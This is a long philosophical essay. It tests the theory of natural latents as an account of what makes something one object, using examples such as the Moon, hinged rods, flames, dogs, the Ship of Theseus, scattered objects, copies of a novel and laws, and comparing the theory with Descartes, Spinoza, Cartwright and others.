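The simplest repair is to say that the Moon is the largest collection of parts that share its pose. This rules out undetached parts such as the northern half, which isn't the largest collection because the southern half shares the pose too. It also rules out the Moon without one rock, because the rock shares the pose.

It makes the problem of attached extras worse, since it requires us to include the lander and the reflectors. It also includes some things that aren't attached. A geostationary satellite orbits about 36,000 kilometres above the equator once a day, so it stays over the same place on the ground. Someone who knew that place could see the satellite and work out which way Earth was facing, so the satellite would be part of Earth.

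The largest collection also depends on how much error we allow. Earth's yearly path around the Sun is about 940 million kilometres long, and the Moon is always within about 400,000 kilometres of Earth. If an observer doesn't know where Earth is on that path, learning the Moon's position would provide about ten bits of information about it. That observer could reasonably treat Earth and the Moon as a single object. But if the observer measures to the millimetre, tides prevent even the Moon's surface from being exactly one rigid body. As with Descartes's watch, there are larger and larger things that move together, and the theory has no rule for where to stop.

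### Requiring a connection

Another repair is to require an unbroken physical connection between the parts, as infants seem to do when they treat two boxes with a visible gap between them as separate. This excludes the satellite and makes Earth and the Moon separate objects. It also excludes scattered objects, some of which we may want to count as objects.

If contact is the only requirement, the lander still counts as part of the Moon. One could also require the parts to be bonded, so that separating them takes more force than their weight. This would exclude the lander, which only rests on the ground. But it would also exclude the Moon's loose boulders and the metres-deep layer of dust and broken rock that covers most of its surface, all of which people ordinarily count as part of the Moon.

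The table compares these rules with ordinary judgement. It assumes that the paralysed men are completely stiff and that their hands have stuck firmly together, so if one falls, the other falls with him.

| Is it part of the same object? | Ordinary judgement | Largest set sharing a pose | Largest connected set sharing a pose | Largest bonded set sharing a pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A loose boulder and the Moon | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
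| An abandoned lander and the Moon | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| The fluid core and the Moon | Yes | No | No | No |
| A geostationary satellite and Earth | No | Yes | No | No |
| A sleeping passenger and the ship | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| One paralysed man and the other | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

None of the rules gets every case right. The bonding rule gives the fewest wrong answers here, but it excludes the entire loose surface, including the ground astronauts walked on, from the Moon.

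Brady and colleagues count two things as separate if they could ever move independently, even if they never do. A crane could lift the lander off the Moon, so the lander would be a separate object. But the Apollo astronauts brought home about 380 kilograms of lunar rock and soil, so that material could move independently too. If everything that could come away from the Moon is a separate object, very little of its surface is part of the Moon.

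The lander differs from the boulders in its material and its history. It was built on Earth and arrived recently. However, meteorites also came from elsewhere, and people are willing to count old ones as part of the Moon. We seem to exclude the lander because we already recognise it as a different kind of thing, as we would expect from Koslicki's rule.

### Finding the parts and the pose together

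These repairs assume that we already know which pose we mean. Otherwise the parts and the pose define each other, as bodies and motion do for Descartes. When a reader raised the same circularity objection about dogs, Wentworth answered that circular definitions are often harmless.

He compares them to pairs of equations. Suppose someone defines $x$ as $2y$ and $y$ as $x/2$. The two definitions are the same equation written two ways, and infinitely many pairs of numbers satisfy them. But if $x = y/2 + 1$ and $y = x/2 + 1$, each number still depends on the other, and the only solution is $x = y = 2$. Clustering algorithms solve problems of this sort. One equation gives the members of each group in terms of the group's summary, and the other gives the summary in terms of the members.

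Suppose someone on shore measures the speeds of six things in a harbour. A ship's funnel, one of its cabins and a sleeping passenger are moving at 5 metres per second. Another passenger is walking toward the bow, so she is moving at 6.5. A pier and a lighthouse are stationary.

The observer starts with a bad guess, putting the funnel, the pier and the walker in one group and everything else in the other. The average speeds of the groups are 3.8 and 3.3. The observer then reassigns each thing to the group whose average is closer to its own speed. The pier and the lighthouse go to the slower group, and the other four go to the faster one. The new averages are 0 and 5.4, and nothing changes group after that. The two groups are now the shore and the ship, and the observer didn't need to identify either in advance.

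This method avoids the circle because the observer can measure the speeds before deciding what the bodies are. Descartes had no similar starting point, since he defined a body's motion as a change in the set of bodies touching it.

The method also deals with undetached parts, at least if the number of groups is right. Each thing goes into one group, so the observer can't end up with both the ship and the front half of the ship. But the procedure doesn't set the number of groups. With three groups, the walking passenger becomes a separate body. The sleeping passenger does so only if the algorithm splits things that have identical speeds, and then it might as easily separate the funnel.

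The reader who raised the charge of circularity did not think clustering solved the problem, because the observer still has to choose what to compare. An observer who compares genomes, fur and barking must already have some idea of what matters in dogs. Wentworth agreed that this is a separate problem, but answered that most reasonable choices lead to roughly the same groups, so the choice doesn't matter much.

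That may be true of dogs, but it is less true of things on the Moon. Grouping by motion and contact puts the lander with the boulders. Grouping by chemical composition separates them, but it also separates the Moon's metallic core from its rocky mantle and puts some lunar rocks with similar rocks on Earth. Grouping by origin separates both the lander and the meteorites from the rest of the Moon. All of these criteria keep most of the Moon's rock together, and they differ mainly on the cases that were already in dispute.

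### The Moon and the Moon's pose

Even if one of these repairs worked perfectly, it would identify a collection of parts and the pose they share. Neither the pose nor the observer's record of it is the Moon. The pose is six numbers that change from minute to minute, and an almanac can list them for next year. The Moon is a physical body that people can land on, with a mass of about 73 billion billion tonnes. A latent variable such as the pose has no mass, and it can have ten bits of entropy, which makes no sense as a description of a rock.

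Adding a chair's shape to the full history of its pose would distinguish the chair from every other one, because two chairs of the same shape can't be in the same place at the same time. This description would still only identify the chair, just as a complete list of someone's past addresses might fit nobody else but isn't a person. The description would also need changes for objects that gradually replace their parts.

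"The Moon is an abstraction over its parts" is false if it means that the Moon itself is a variable, but plausible if it means that an observer's concept of the Moon includes a summary of what the parts share. *The Concepts* takes a position somewhere between these, claiming that having the two latents is, in some sense, what makes a chair a coherent thing to *view* as a single rigid body. This is mainly a claim about when it is useful to treat many parts as one thing.

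People who disagree about what exists could all accept that claim, so the theory of natural latents doesn't answer van Inwagen's question. Van Inwagen denies that there is a Moon, but he could agree that a great many particles in the sky share a pose and that astronomers have good reason to track it. The theorems concern only the parts and the latent, so they don't require that the parts make up a further object. Universalists believe in the Moon, its northern half and the trout-turkey, and they could use shared information to explain why people have a name for trout but not for trout-turkeys. Lewis, a universalist, wanted to explain this with his basic physical properties.

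It also doesn't explain why the parts stay together. Descartes had a similar problem when he said that only rest holds the parts of a body together, which doesn't explain why a stone survives a knock. On an ordinary day, the positions of two coupled railway wagons may share as much information as those of two lorries in a close convoy. If the driver in front brakes hard or turns off the road, only the wagons are sure to stay together. To predict this, an observer must either know about the coupling or have seen enough sudden stops for the difference to appear in the probabilities.

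## Bodies that bend, flow or replace their parts

Two coupled railway wagons stay together but don't form a single rigid body. On a curve they point in slightly different directions, so an observer who sees one wagon can't tell exactly which way the other is facing. Other objects change even more. An arm bends, the water in a river flows away, and an animal replaces much of its material. Simple models show which shared information is lost first.

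### Two rods on a hinge

Suppose two thin rods lie on a table, joined end to end by a free hinge. Describing the placement of two separate rods would take six numbers, since each has a position (two numbers) and a direction (one). Describing the hinged pair takes only four, because the hinged ends are always in the same place.

An observer can work out the hinge's position from either rod. If the rods turn freely, the direction of one gives no information about the direction of the other, so the rods share no other information. The hinge's position is therefore an exact natural latent over the two rods. Wentworth and Lorell require a fixed constraint, which here is that two ends coincide, and the constraint's value is the place where they meet.

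A hinge that has rusted solid makes the pair a rigid body, so the rods share a direction too. Many real hinges are somewhere in between. Suppose the hinge could be at any of 1,024 places and each rod could point in any of 256 directions. The position then accounts for ten bits of shared information, and the direction adds up to eight more:

| Hinge | Directions open to one rod, given the other | Shared information (bits) | Still shared given the hinge's position (bits) |
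|---|---|---|---|
| Rusted solid | 1 | 18 | 8 |
| Very stiff | 16 | 14 | 4 |
| Opens through half a turn | 128 | 11 | 1 |
| Free | 256 | 10 | 0 |

With a partly free hinge, the two rods share some information beyond the hinge's position, but no exact summary captures it. Neighbouring directions of one rod allow overlapping ranges of directions for the other, so the hinge's position is the only thing an observer can work out exactly from either rod.

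Joints between solid bodies in three dimensions can preserve much more shared information. The lid and base of a laptop share five of the six numbers that describe each one's pose, all except how far the lid is open.

### From three rods to a hundred

Three rods, A, B and C, are joined in a row by hinges AB and BC. The position of rod C fixes where BC is, but only narrows AB down to a circle around BC. Likewise, the position of rod A only narrows BC down to a circle around AB. An observer can therefore locate each hinge from either of the rods it joins, but not from the third rod alone.

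No other quantity can replace them exactly. If a quantity can be calculated from A alone or from C alone, always with the same result, it can't change when A and B swing around hinge BC, because C stays still. But this swing moves hinge AB. The quantity also can't change when B and C then swing around AB, because A stays still. Repeating these two moves can bring the chain to any part of the table without changing the quantity, so it carries no information about where the chain is.

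The weak form of redundancy, which ignores one part at a time, is too easy to satisfy. Each hinge in a chain belongs to two rods, so the positions of all the hinges can still be worked out when any one rod is ignored. The full list of hinge positions also mediates, so it meets both conditions. But it barely summarizes the chain. A chain of 100 rods on a table takes 102 numbers to describe, and the hinge positions determine 100 of them, leaving out only the directions of the two end rods.

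An approximate summary is more useful. If the links are 1 cm long and every joint is free, the chain could stretch to a metre, but the links usually point in different directions and largely cancel out. Each link contributes one square centimetre to the average squared distance between the ends, and links that point independently contribute nothing more in combination. The total is 100 square centimetres, so the typical distance is 10 cm. (This ignores the fact that real links can't pass through each other.)

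An observer who knows the position of one end of the chain therefore knows the position of the other to within about 10 cm. If the observer otherwise knows the chain's location only to within about 10 metres in each direction, the first end's position gives about 14 bits of information about the other's. The direction of the first link gives no information about the direction of the last.

Stiffer joints only delay the loss. If each joint bends by about 10 degrees at random, the direction is uncertain by 30 degrees after nine joints and by about 100 degrees after a hundred, which is little better than a guess. Wentworth's essay *The Telephone Theorem* compares such losses to the game in which people whisper a message down a line. Location also becomes uncertain along the chain, but the ends of a million-link chain are still typically only 10 metres apart.

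The chain keeps the lengths and order of its links, so distances measured along it stay the same while straight-line distances between its parts change. Rolling up a sheet of paper similarly brings two corners together without changing the distance between them along the surface. A soft lump of clay doesn't keep even these distances, but its parts still share a rough location, which was enough for infants to keep track of a soft lump behind its own screen.

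### When a gas becomes a solid

The textbook chapter *17. Phase change* defines a solid by its constant volume and shape, and notes that a liquid keeps its volume but not its shape. Wentworth and Lorell describe such differences by which facts the parts share.

One example is a gas at equilibrium in a fixed container. An observer can estimate its temperature precisely from any one chunk that contains enough molecules. Collisions scramble the details so thoroughly that chunks some distance apart are nearly independent once the observer knows the temperature. Temperature is therefore a natural latent over the chunks. If the gas is in a piston that exchanges heat and gas with its surroundings, its pressure and density can vary too. Any two of temperature, pressure and density are then enough, because the ideal gas law gives the third.

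If the gas cools until it solidifies, it gains a pose and a lasting geometry, like the chair. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that these replace temperature and pressure as the natural latents. For them, the defining feature of a phase change is that the shared variables themselves change, not only their values.

A second example is a standard model of a magnet, a grid of tiny magnets that each tend to line up with their neighbours. When this tendency is weak, distant magnets share no information, so the natural latent is empty. When it is strong, most of the magnets point the same way, and an observer can find the common direction from any large enough patch.

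The account of freezing needs a correction. A block of ice at equilibrium also has one temperature, which an observer can measure in any piece of it, so its parts share both a pose and a temperature. They no longer share a pressure, because a solid can be under more stress in one place than in another. Wentworth and Lorell allow for the shared temperature by treating it as a background fact in their discussion of the chair.

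Temperature and pressure are also poor guides to where one object ends and another begins. Two pistons that push against each other settle at the same pressure, and two in thermal contact settle at the same temperature, as a cup of tea and the table do. Pose is a better guide, although it fails for the lander on the Moon.

Whether something is solid can depend on the timescale. Pitch shatters under a hammer but flows over years. Wentworth and Lorell's paper calls such cases timescale separation. Over some period, one part of a system's state may be almost certain to stay the same while the rest gets thoroughly scrambled. The part that stays the same is then approximately a natural latent between the system's states at the start and end of the period. For a lump of pitch, that part includes the shape if the period is a minute, but little more than the volume if it is a century.

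### A river, a flame and a cloud

Two parts of a river can share information even though their water doesn't stay together. Where the flow is steady and no tributaries join, the same volume of water passes every point each second. If that volume is 100 cubic metres, the water averages 2 metres per second where the channel has a cross-section of 50 square metres, and half a metre per second where it has 200. Someone with a survey of the channel can therefore measure the speed at one bridge and calculate it at the next. The flow rate corresponds to the chair's pose, and the channel's shape to the chair's geometry. But the bed and banks form the channel, so the lasting part of the river's description is mostly about the ground.

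An observer can estimate a candle flame's position, height and lean from part of the flame. Fresh gas replaces the gas in the flame several times a second, and the wick keeps the flame in place. If someone blows the candle out and lights it again, the relit flame will look almost the same. An observer can't tell from its shape and position whether it is the same flame, though the interruption suggests that it isn't.

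The parts of a drifting cloud share a rough location and the speed of the wind. Neighbouring clouds drift on the same wind, so common motion doesn't distinguish them. Some clouds don't move with their own droplets. When moist air flows over a mountain, a lens-shaped cloud can stay in one place for hours while the wind blows through it. Droplets condense at the upwind edge and evaporate at the downwind edge.

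An observer could easily find a stationary cloud by recording which places were cloudy, but never by following individual droplets. For a chair, it makes little difference whether the parts are pieces of matter or regions of space, but for flames and stationary clouds they have to be regions. This fits Wentworth's preference for dividing the world by place and time.

### A dog, atom by atom

Animals bend, but someone who sees a dog's head still knows where its tail is to within a metre or so. It is harder to find small parts that reveal what an animal is or what a machine is doing. Ruthenis, a writer on LessWrong, raised this problem in reply to the essay on the chair. The state of a single atom doesn't show whether it is in a dog, a cat or an elephant. A larger piece or a strand of DNA may reveal the animal, but a larger part isn't always enough. In a precisely engineered nanomachine, one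 appendage might be in the same position whether the machine is gathering resources or travelling fast.

A toy machine with two arms illustrates the difficulty precisely. Each arm is independently out or in with equal probability, and the machine travels if exactly one arm is out (the "exclusive or", or XOR, rule). Either arm alone gives no information about whether the machine is travelling, but both together determine it. This information is synergistic, and it fails both conditions for a natural latent. Redundancy fails because an observer can't infer the machine's state from one arm. Mediation requires the arms to share no information once the state is known. It fails because someone who knows whether the machine is travelling can work out one arm's position from the other's, so the arms share one bit of information given the state.

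Wentworth agreed that neither form of redundancy is right for most everyday objects. The strong form would require an observer to recognise a dog from a single atom, which nobody can do. The weak form requires only that the dog be recognisable after one atom is removed, when far more could be removed. He suggested an intermediate condition, in which an observer can recognise the dog from most random selections of, say, 2 percent of its atoms. He hoped to show that the parts would then be nearly independent given the latent, with an error that shrinks as the percentage does.

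He also explained why the simple version fails. XOR tricks can spread a fact across many parts so that any 2 percent of them reveal it but a smaller selection reveals nothing. Ruthenis discusses a neat example, Shamir's scheme for sharing secrets, in *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1* (2025). To see how it works, choose a secret number and draw a straight line with a random slope that crosses the vertical axis at that number. Then give each of 100 people one point on the line. Any two people can draw the line and read off the secret, but one person learns nothing, because a line through a single point could cross the axis anywhere. (The real scheme does the arithmetic with remainders after division by a prime number, which makes this exact.)

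Any 2 percent of the points are enough to determine the secret, but the secret doesn't mediate between the points, because someone who knows the secret and sees one point can draw the line and find all the others.

Wentworth thought that such constructions need parts with exponentially large entropy, so a reasonable limit on the size of the parts might rule them out. But Shamir's scheme with 100 parts needs fewer than seven bits per part, and this grows only with the logarithm of the number of parts. A limit would have to be very strict to exclude it. It may be more promising to argue that physical bodies rarely store facts in such codes.

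Ruthenis also objected that randomly selecting a flat percentage of the parts ignores where the parts are and how informative each one is. A short run of consecutive letters is usually enough to identify a book's topic, but many more letters would be needed if they were picked from all over the book. The nanomachine may be the reverse, with three distant atoms revealing more than a whole appendage. Some parts are also far more informative than others, such as a book's chapter titles compared with an anecdote.

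### Levels of parts and chosen subsets

Ruthenis proposes giving synergistic information its own variables. A synergistic variable carries as much information as possible about a whole set of parts and none about any smaller subset of them. One example is whether the toy machine is travelling. A second example, the shape made by eight adjacent cells that are on in a grid of 10,000, works less well. Ruthenis says that the shape gives approximately no information about any given subset of the cells. That may be true of a few cells, but any 9,999 of them determine the shape, because an observer can count the cells that are on and infer the state of the missing one. The shape therefore meets the weak redundancy condition.

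The procedure is to find the synergistic variable for every set of parts, add these variables to the original list, and look for redundancy in the longer list. A dog's DNA, the shape of its skull and its bark all depend on the arrangement of many atoms, but each is enough to identify the animal as a dog. "Dog" can therefore be redundant over these features without being redundant over atoms. The features may themselves have lower-level features as parts, which gives a hierarchy from atoms up to animals.

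This redundancy depends on what the observer already knows. A dog's head could belong to a statue or a laboratory-made chimera, so an observer who sees one can conclude that the whole is a dog only if they already know it is an ordinary animal. Levels also help only if the parts at some level are informative. They would help with a machine if an observer could tell from any one module what the whole was doing. They would not help with the two-armed machine, because an observer could know everything about one arm and still not know whether the machine was travelling.

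Ruthenis acknowledges several problems. The definitions of synergistic and redundant variables are unsettled. The procedure also counts some information twice. For example, the two arms together have two bits of entropy, but a list that includes the machine's state has three. The number of sets also grows too quickly for anyone to check them all, since even twenty parts have more than a million subsets.

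A reader suggested a simpler definition of redundancy, over whichever subsets of parts are enough to determine the latent. These subsets can overlap and vary in size. The strong form then uses each individual part as a subset, and the weak form uses each set that leaves out one part. A dog could be redundant over its strands of DNA and its larger body parts, and hinge AB is redundant over rods A and B but not C.

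This risks making redundancy trivial, since any variable is redundant over the subsets that determine it. The state of the two-armed machine would count as redundant, even though the only subset that determines it is both arms together. The idea is informative only if the subsets are small and numerous, and if the latent also explains what they have in common. Readers have suggested ranking latents on these measures, which would replace a single definition with a trade-off.

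Recognising one particular dog is sometimes easier than recognising dogs as a kind, because almost every cell in the dog carries a copy of its genome, and few other dogs have the same one. As in the squirrel example, the genome lasts while the animal's material changes.

### Replacing planks and cells

In the ancient puzzle of the Ship of Theseus, the Athenians preserve a ship by replacing its planks as they rot, until none of the original wood remains. Thomas Hobbes imagined that someone also keeps the old planks and reassembles them in the same arrangement. There are then two ships, each with a claim to be the original.

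Both ships have the original's geometry, so geometry doesn't distinguish them. The repaired ship has an unbroken history of poses, whereas the rebuilt one was a heap of planks for part of the time. But the rebuilt ship has the original's wood, with the same grain and nail holes. An observer predicting where the ship will be tomorrow should follow the repaired one, and a historian dating the timber should follow the planks. The theory of natural latents describes what each ship shares with the original, but gives no reason why one kind of shared information should determine which ship is the original.

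A living body replaces its parts at different rates. The lining of the gut renews itself within about a week and red blood cells last about four months, but most neurons in the brain's cortex last a lifetime. If a dog's parts are particular atoms, many of them will soon scatter and no longer share a pose with the rest. If the parts are roles, such as "whatever cells make up the left ear", the dog will still have the same parts next year. But to identify the left ear next year, an observer must already know which animal to look at. So when a body replaces its parts, taking the list of parts as given, as the theorems do, assumes much of what an account of persistence should explain.

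The genome helps identify a body that replaces its cells, because new cells copy it from old ones. An observer could read it from cells taken years apart, so it is redundant over time as well as over the body. However, an observer can't use the genome to tell identical twins apart, since theirs are nearly the same, or to find where an animal's body ends, since a severed leg keeps its DNA.

### Geometry that drifts

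Unlike the wooden chair, living bodies and repaired ships slowly change shape. Suppose an object's length changes at random by about a millimetre a year, and an observer starts out knowing it only to within about a metre. The table gives the information that the original length shares with the length at a later date, assuming bell curves:

| Years between measurements | Shared information (bits) |
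|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 |
| 100 | 6.6 |
| 10,000 | 3.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.5 |

Like adjacent links in the jointed chain, neighbouring years have almost everything in common. The first and last years share much less, so no single precise length is redundant over the whole history. A rounded length would be redundant over a century or so. Over much longer periods, a slowly changing geometry can account for persistence only from one year to the next.

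Letting an object persist through any series of small changes is too permissive. A carpenter who altered a ship by one plank a day could eventually turn it into a barn, although each day's structure would be almost the same as the previous day's. The barn would still count as the ship unless there were a limit on the total change, and the theory doesn't provide one.

How fast the ship's shape drifts depends on how people repair it. If they copy each new plank from the one before, with an error of about a millimetre, the hundredth replacement will typically be off by a centimetre. If they instead cut every plank from the original drawing, which isn't part of the ship, the error stays at about a millimetre and the shape doesn't drift.

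Some changes of shape are predictable. Astronomers can calculate the lunar tide, and an observer who knows how dogs grow can use a puppy's build to predict the adult's. A caterpillar's shape is much less useful for predicting the butterfly's because the two have little in common, so an observer would have to rely on the animal's genome or its continuous history to link the two.

### Spinoza's fixed pattern

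Baruch Spinoza proposed that an individual can last through such changes if its parts keep affecting one another in the same way. His *Ethics*, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Spinoza's Physical Theory*, defines several bodies as one individual if other bodies press them together, or if they "communicate their motions to each other in a certain fixed manner", even when they move at different speeds.

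Spinoza concluded that an individual stays the same when similar bodies replace its parts, as long as the pattern continues. It also stays the same when its parts grow or shrink in proportion, and whether the whole moves or rests. This account fits a living body, which he said needs many other bodies to regenerate it continually. It fits the hinged rods too, because pushing one pulls on the other in a way that depends on the hinge, whatever the angle between them.

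Unlike latents such as pose or geometry, the fixed pattern is a rule for how the motion of one part affects the others. A single snapshot may not reveal it. A photograph of two hinged rods, for example, doesn't show whether the hinge is free or rusted. But an observer could film the rods for an hour on Monday and again on Friday and work out the rule from either film. If the detailed movements on the two days are otherwise unrelated, the rule is a natural latent over the films. Ruthenis makes the related suggestion that once an observer has inferred a system's laws, those laws can serve as variables for the next level of abstraction.

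Spinoza's definition also concerns why things stay together. Coupled wagons transmit forces to each other, unlike lorries in a convoy. A ball's shadow moves with the ball but exerts no force on it.

The definition has familiar problems with boundaries. The lander and the lunar surface press on each other, so they would seem to form one individual, as would the two paralysed men with their hands stuck together. Spinoza accepted very large individuals, arguing that individuals can combine into larger ones until the whole of nature is a single individual, which stays the same while its parts vary endlessly. A dog is still the same dog after a stiff knee changes how it transmits motion, but Spinoza didn't specify how much a pattern can change before the individual is gone.

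Spinoza's account is also circular. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that he defines an individual as a union of several bodies, so the definition can't explain what the first bodies are. He starts with "the simplest bodies", but distinguishes these only by their motion and rest, which seem to presuppose bodies that move and rest. Descartes's account is circular in much the same way. In a late letter, Spinoza wrote that Descartes was wrong to define matter by extension, and hoped to set out his own view in proper order, but he died before he could.

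The philosopher Jonathan Bennett tries to break the circle by denying that Spinoza meant ordinary motion. On his reading, the basic facts are about how some unknown quality varies from region to region, and a body is a continuous path of similar patterns through those regions. Bennett compares a moving body to a thaw that crosses a landscape. The snow line moves as different places become free of snow, but no object moves with it. The stationary cloud over the mountain is the opposite case, because its pattern stays in place while matter moves through it.

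The encyclopedia objects that a thaw is a poor model for bodies in general, because the melting ice crystals and the solid ground beneath them are already bodies. This objection is serious for an account of what bodies ultimately are, but less so for an account of how observers form concepts of them. An observer can start from the brightness or temperature of each place, as the observer on shore started from measured speeds.

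## Scattered and non-spatial individuals

Bodies that bend or replace their material mostly stay in one piece, but many things that people name and count are not in one piece. New Zealand has two large islands with a strait between them, and a flock consists of separate birds with air between them. A novel or a company doesn't seem to be in any particular place. These are hard cases for the proposal about the Moon, which relies on one part revealing where the others are.

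### A pipe in two pieces

Cartwright (1975), in *Scattered Objects*, starts from Thomas Hobbes's definition of a body as something that doesn't depend on our thought and that coincides with some part of space. He accepts that a material object must fill a part of space, and asks what counts as a part of space. Following a suggestion from the logician Alfred Tarski, he identifies these parts with what topologists call open domains. Roughly, an open domain is a region that has some volume, leaves out its own surface and has no cracks or missing points inside. A ball without its surface is an open domain, and so are two such balls a mile apart, taken together. This definition of a part of space therefore doesn't require an object to be in one piece.

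Everyday examples suggest that some objects are in several pieces. Futility Closet's *Scattered Objects* (2013), a blog post, quotes Cartwright on a pipe lying on his desk with its stem removed. He argues that it is still a pipe, since "otherwise no pipe could survive a thorough cleaning". He also owned a two-volume book by the philosopher John McTaggart, with one volume in Cambridge and the other in Boston. If the pipe is one thing despite a gap of a few centimetres, it is hard to see why a few miles should matter to the book. The post then asks whether the Eiffel Tower and Boston's Old North Church also make up a thing and, if not, why not.

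The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Cartwright among the universalists, who hold that any things together compose an object and so accept the tower and church as one object. Anyone who rejects universalism has to find a difference between that pair and the pipe.

Scattered objects also pose a problem for a natural definition of connection. Blumson and Singh (2020) discuss Alfred North Whitehead's principle that two things are connected if something overlaps both and every part of it overlaps at least one of them. Europe and Asia count as connected because Russia overlaps both. But if New Zealand exists, its North and South Islands also count as connected, because New Zealand overlaps both. One must therefore reject either the principle or the existence of the scattered country.

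Shared pose classifies these examples badly. Most people would call the two volumes of McTaggart one thing and the Eiffel Tower and the Old North Church two, but only the buildings share a pose. Anyone with a globe who knew the tower's position and orientation in space could work out where the church was. Apart from the couple of centimetres a year by which their plates move apart, the buildings are almost as rigid a pair as two lunar craters. The volumes share no pose, since Cartwright could carry either one home without the other. Taking the largest collection that shares a pose would replace the buildings with the whole Earth, but it still wouldn't count the two volumes as one thing.

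### Stars that travel together

Astronomers identify some scattered things by their common motion. The Hyades, the nearest star cluster to the Sun, is about 150 light-years away and moves relative to the Sun at about 46 kilometres per second. The velocities of its stars differ from the average by only about 0.3 kilometres per second in any one direction.

The stars' paths are nearly parallel, so they seem to meet at one point on the sky, as railway tracks seem to meet in the distance. Astronomers look for stars that move across the sky toward that point, then check that each star's distance and its speed along the line of sight also fit. They average the velocities of the accepted stars and use the result to repeat the selection. The observer in the harbour separated the ship from the shore in much the same way.

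Suppose an observer expects the velocities of nearby stars to vary with a standard deviation of 30 kilometres per second in each direction. By the formula for normally distributed variables, any two members of the Hyades share about 6 bits of information about their velocity in each direction, or 18 bits in all. They share less about position, since knowing one star's position locates another only to within ten or twenty light-years. The cluster also has no fixed geometry, since a star moving at 0.3 kilometres per second relative to the others covers a light-year in about a million years, and the cluster is more than 600 million years old. Gravity has held its core together for that time, though stars on the outskirts escape.

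Common motion alone is not enough to identify the cluster. Many other stars near the Sun have roughly the same velocity as the Hyades, but their ages and chemical compositions show that they didn't form with the cluster. Astronomers attribute much of this shared motion to the Galaxy's bar and spiral arms, whose gravity pushes unrelated stars into similar orbits. The stars share information because something outside them acts on them all, as with the walls that darken when a cloud covers the sun.

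Shared information also fades gradually. Futility Closet asks when a dispersing flock of birds stops being a flock. If an observer knows where the flock is only to within 5 kilometres, and the birds are typically 25 metres from its centre along each axis, then two birds share about 7 bits per axis. This falls to 4 bits when the typical distance is 250 metres, and to 0.2 bits at 5 kilometres. By then the birds are plainly no longer a flock, but the gradual decline gives no exact point at which they stopped being one.

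### A suit in two rooms

When a suit's jacket is in the bedroom and its trousers are in the laundry, the two pieces share neither a place nor a motion. They still share information, because you can tell the cloth of the trousers and roughly their size from the jacket. If the tailor stocks 1,024 equally popular cloths, the cloth alone accounts for ten bits of this shared information.

But if fifty customers of the same build bought the same suit, all hundred garments share those ten bits, and the jacket doesn't show which trousers belong with it. The two pieces seem to be one suit because somebody made or sold them as a pair and somebody wears them together. Similarly, volume one of Cartwright's McTaggart carries a good deal of information about volume two, but it carries just as much about every other copy of volume two from the same printing.

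Koslicki's rule handles these cases more easily because it lets the kind of object determine how its parts must be arranged. Pipes and suits are kinds of objects that people routinely take apart, whereas human beings are not. Koslicki points out that it would be odd to use the name "Bismarck" for the scattered bits of soil that the statesman's remains have become, since they don't compose a human being. The rule still needs a list of kinds, which must now specify how much scattering each kind can survive.

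### Infants who count groups

Karen Wynn, Paul Bloom and Wen-Chi Chiang reported in 2002 that five-month-olds can count groups, although the experiments with boxes and sand suggested that infants treat only connected bodies as objects. The researchers habituated some infants to two moving groups of three shapes and others to four groups of three. All the infants then saw one display of two groups of four shapes and another of four groups of two, and they looked longer at the display with the new number of groups. Neither the total number of shapes nor the size of the groups explains this, since both displays contained eight shapes and both two and four differ from three by one.

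The infants' success suggests that they can count things other than connected bodies. This is consistent with the principle of cohesion, which concerns only which surfaces belong to one object. An infant could follow it and still count groups, just as an adult can count three flocks without taking each flock to be a connected body. The experiment didn't test whether infants would reach for a group as a unit or be surprised if it broke up.

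The sand and blocks that eight-month-olds lost count of were hidden behind a screen, whereas the groups of shapes were in view. Infants may be able to count any clump they can see but need a connected body to keep track of something out of sight. If so, shared information would have a modest role in forming the visible groups, though the shapes in each group were also close together, which might have been enough to group them.

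### One novel, many copies

Philosophers disagree about how widely to use the word "object". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ordinary Objects* uses it only for individual material things, not for numbers or events. Another entry in the same encyclopedia describes a view on which universals, gods, books, colleges and works of music belong to one very general category. Whichever usage is better, people have concepts of particular novels and companies, and an account of one-of-a-kind concepts should cover them.

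A novel's most obvious parts are its chapters. Someone who reads one chapter of a detective story learns the setting, the style and some of the characters' names, all of which will probably recur, but not the rest of the plot. The murderer's identity may even be synergistic information, which can be inferred only by combining clues from several chapters. By a common estimate, English text carries about one bit per letter for a reader who makes full use of the context. A novel of 500,000 letters then contains about 500,000 bits, and a chapter one fiftieth as long contains only about 10,000, so no single chapter could determine the whole novel.

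The result is quite different when the parts are copies of a text. The whole text can be recovered from any complete copy, so it is redundant over the copies. Given the text, a coffee stain or a torn page in one copy provides no information about another, so the text also mediates between the copies and is a very good natural latent.

Editors of ancient works use the information that copies share to reconstruct a lost original. Suppose three scribes each copy an original of 100,000 words and each gets one word in a hundred wrong. A single copy has about 1,000 errors. If the scribes worked independently, choosing the reading found in at least two copies leaves about 30 words in doubt, because two scribes rarely miscopy the same word. If two copies share many errors, the editor concludes that both scribes used the same faulty source. In the terms of the theory, the original text no longer mediates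 between those two copies, and the source's errors are another latent they share.

The choice of copies affects the answer, as the choice of parts did for the Moon. Copies from one printing share a typeface and misprints as well as a text, while a translation shares the story with the original but hardly any of the words. The theorems don't determine whether translations count as copies of the novel, so anyone who wants to know which of these summaries is the novel must decide that first.

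A larger difference from the Moon is that a novel's copies aren't parts of it, as craters are of the Moon. Destroying one copy doesn't make the story any shorter. The copies are instances of the novel, just as individual dogs are instances of the category "dog". This fits Wentworth's general idea that a good abstraction is available in many places, but it doesn't support the narrower proposal that an individual is information shared among its own parts, because the novel qualifies as an abstraction for the same reason that a category does.

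The two ideas are closer together in the case of a novel that exists only as one manuscript. There is no second copy to share information with, but the manuscript contains the same text on Monday and on Friday, so the text is a latent over time, like the chair's geometry. Even so, the text belongs to the manuscript as a shape belongs to a chair, and publishing the novel would put the same text into thousands of other things.

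### Laws and the people who know them

Wentworth and Lorell discuss laws because critics often cite them as concepts that people simply make up. They reply by comparing laws to vehicles. Minivans and pickup trucks form two clusters, which manufacturers could change by building enough vehicles of other kinds, but an observer can't change them just by thinking about the existing vehicles differently. Similarly, people could adopt new laws, but a visiting alien could change the laws only by getting many people to behave differently.

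On Wentworth and Lorell's account, a law is redundant over the people, police and courts who know it and apply it fairly consistently. The alien could learn the law from any large enough group of them, so any natural latent over those groups must include it. They explicitly leave out the independence condition, their other name for mediation, and explain that for something as abstract as a law, this condition usually requires conditioning on many lower-level facts.

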